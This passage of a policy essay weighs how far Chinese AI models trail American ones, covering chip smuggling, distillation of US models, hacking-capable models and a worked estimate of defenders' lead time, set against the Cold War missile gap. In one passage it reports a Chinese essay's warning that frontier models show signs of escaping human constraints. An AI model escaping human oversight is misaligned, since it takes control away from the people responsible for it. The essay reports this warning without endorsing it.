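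Five months is only slightly less than six, and Barry's estimate for the same Chinese model is six to seven months. Counting from February, when Anthropic reportedly had Mythos, also gives about seven months. The measurements do not show that the lead had collapsed, though the chairmen were right to worry about a freely available model that can attack computers.

### Chips and data centers

Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train AI models and run them for customers. An analyst could estimate China's supply as:

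usable chips = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad − chips retired

Sales records help estimate the first term, and photographs of data centers give a rough check on the total. A photograph can show a building, its power lines and its cooling equipment, but not which chips are inside or who is using them. Photographs of the Backfire bomber likewise could not show its fuel tanks.

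The number of smuggled chips is the most uncertain part of the estimate. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. His testimony is evidence that smuggling happens, but not of how many chips are smuggled. Seized shipments set a minimum, but if inspectors catch only a small share, the total could be large even in a year with few seizures.

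Suppose, using invented figures, that China has 800,000 advanced chips from known sources and that smugglers have added between 50,000 and 400,000. The total would be between 850,000 and 1.2 million. This uncertainty hardly affects assessments of released models, because testers can measure directly what those models do. It matters much more for forecasting the next generation and for estimating how many copies of a model China could run at once.

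An impressive model is weak evidence of chip smuggling by itself. Better engineering, legal chips, or copying from American models could also explain it. An analyst who credits the same improvement in full to two of these causes counts it twice.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work. The agencies reported that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) through millions of requests, partly through resellers that hid who was asking.

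A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), confirms that the practice is common. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

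It is much less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens are a small share. But the Shanghai project suggests that a few thousand well-chosen answers can be worth collecting, so the amount of data is a poor guide to how much it matters.

The agencies' dates also raise doubts. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. CAISI dates OpenAI's release of GPT-5 to around late summer 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions or combined several periods in one list. They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most, which is enough time to adjust a nearly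 finished model but probably not to build a very large one.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well. Their dispute is about a quantity nobody has measured:

effect of distillation = lag without it − lag with it

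Testers can measure only the second term, but analysts can still look for evidence more likely under one view than the other. A model that had learned mainly by copying should be weakest where American companies refuse to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. GLM-5.3 fits this explanation less well because it was strong at building attacks, as was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. However, Z.ai could have learned some of this skill from other American models, and the security agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5.

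Cutting off access would be a better test. In an April memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at blocking it. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. If the lag stays near six months despite effective blocking, the official's view becomes less likely. If it grows to nine, the cause will be hard to identify, because Washington also announced tighter limits on chip sales in November.

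### What China wants, and how it sees the United States

Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. He said they want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, research and government, though the armed forces have long sought it too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in different ways from American ones, partly because of government policy and partly because of constraints on the industry.

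If this is right, an American analyst who assumes that China is racing toward the same goal is mirror-imaging, and may also be tracking the wrong measure. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the United States, by betting on frontier models, could lose ground to cheaper open ones. China could then gain influence even while its models remained six months behind.

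The congressional chairmen see open-weight models as a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent. They quote a Chinese government directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," and researchers at a state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." They also point to state funding for developers that lose money. This is evidence of official support, but a company with too few chips to serve users worldwide would also have a reason to let customers run its models themselves. Robert Jervis's warning about governments that see too much planning in a rival's behavior applies here.

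Chinese military papers have similar limits as evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of American models to train their own systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Such papers show what researchers are trying to do but not what the armed forces have put into service.

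Official writing on the dangers of AI is also soft data. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Because party officials read *Qiushi*, the essay probably shows that they are now allowed to discuss this danger openly. If a dictatorship tells its own officials the truth, as Team B assumed, the essay would be proof of sincere concern.

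That goes too far, because a government might publish such an essay whether it feared losing control of AI, wanted to lead international rule-making, or wanted to slow a rival that was ahead. American officials have also voiced concern, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) notes, while American companies kept building. Actions that are harder to fake would be better evidence, such as a Chinese developer delaying a strong model because of a safety rule, or Beijing accepting inspections that also covered its own laboratories.

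Chinese judgments of the United States are just as hard to interpret. *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), on the business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), includes a Chinese magazine's introduction to an American think tank report on Chinese AI. The magazine's editors called the report a product of confrontational thinking and argued that such warnings serve to lobby the US government to suppress China. They also accused Washington of weaponizing technology that other countries depend on, much as the congressional chairmen accuse Beijing of trying to do.

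Chinese researchers have been more candid about ability. The Shanghai team warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs, a concern that makes sense only if those companies are ahead.

### The argument over another false gap

In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared warnings of an "AI gap" with the missile gap. The article noted that the United States and its allies still dominated the semiconductor supply chain, high-impact research and AI talent. It also cited the engineer Missy Cummings, who argued that a country could easily fake advances in AI and lead others to spend heavily on abilities that might be unachievable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has also warned of another false gap.

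The warning has held up in one respect, because American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, by Epoch's index. Officials and companies also have reasons to choose alarming or reassuring figures, as the armed services did. In 2025 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published its evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates." In 2026 the congressional chairmen were arguing for new restrictions, and Anthropic, which warned about GLM-5.3, sells models that compete with it.

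Critics of the comparison can answer that Americans have underestimated China too. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months "in what seems like the blink of an eye." Epoch's longest measured lag since 2023 was 14 months, so part of this sudden advance may be a late correction of an old underestimate. The advantages the 2022 article listed were real, but they did not keep Chinese models years behind. Analysts made a related mistake in the 1960s, when they thought the difficulty of catching up would limit the Soviet missile force.

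Another objection is that software can be copied and hidden. The Soviet Union had to build its own missiles, and satellites could eventually see the launchers. A finished AI model is a set of files that users can adapt and rename until its origin is hard to trace, and a government could keep a strong model secret. But running millions of copies still takes chips and electricity.

A short lead might also matter more in AI than it did in missiles, if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is 7 index points ahead and both sides gain 14 points a year, so the follower is six months behind. If AI doubles the leader's pace for a year and the follower's stays the same, the lead grows to 21 points, or 18 months at the follower's pace. But if the follower gets the same acceleration six months later, the lead settles at 14 points, which is still six months at the new pace. How much a short lead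 matters therefore depends partly on how quickly rivals can copy the methods behind the acceleration, and distillation could help them do so.

The missile-gap comparison is weakest for released models, because exaggeration is easier to catch when outsiders can run the models themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Testers examined Kimi K3 within a week of its release, while analysts took about four years to disprove the missile gap. Americans then feared that the Soviet Union was ahead, but most measurements now put the United States ahead of China, and the argument is over how far. China also has far greater resources than the Soviet Union had. The Chinese editors on Huxiu quote a White House document that calls the Chinese challenge greater than any in the Cold War, because the Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one.

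The comparison fits unreleased models and state projects much better, because there analysts again have to fill gaps with assumptions about what a rival needs. Those gaps could grow, since the congressional chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, American testers will lose their best evidence.

### A worked estimate: how long defenders have

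When an American company builds a model that is unusually good at attacking computers, defenders need to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download a Chinese model that matches it, because that determines how quickly they must repair their software. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave selected defenders access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived.

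The evidence puts the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and five to seven for GLM-5.3, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. These figures cover only a few models, and several testers measured the same ones, so the results are not independent. A reasonable best estimate is six months, with a 10 percent chance of less than three and a 10 percent chance of more than twelve. The median is based on the measurements, but the width of the range is a judgment that allows for a strong model that a Chinese company has not yet released and for American companies blocking more distillation.

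Deciding how much to hedge is separate from making the estimate. The congressional chairmen cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese AI tool running on a DeepSeek model. Suppose defenders decide that finishing a month too late is nine times as bad as finishing a month too early. Under the rule for choosing a margin, they should then plan for the 10th percentile, which means finishing within three months.

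Planners could write, "Our best estimate is six months, but we will act as if it were three." Anyone who shortened this to "China is three months behind" would be presenting the worst case as the estimate. Caution can also compound. If an analyst takes the shortest measured lag, four months, and subtracts one because the gap seems to be narrowing, and an official then halves the result, the plan allows six weeks. Under the best estimate, with a lognormal distribution, the chance of a lag that short is only about 1 in 200.

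The analyst should record the lag for each new open-weight model that takes the lead in hacking. If the lags were independent, two in a row under three months would have about a 1 percent chance under the current estimate, so seeing them would be a good reason to replace it. The hedge can change without any news from China. If better tools made repairs easier to speed up in an emergency, so that being a month late was only three times as bad as being a month early, the defenders could plan for about four months while their best estimate stayed at six.
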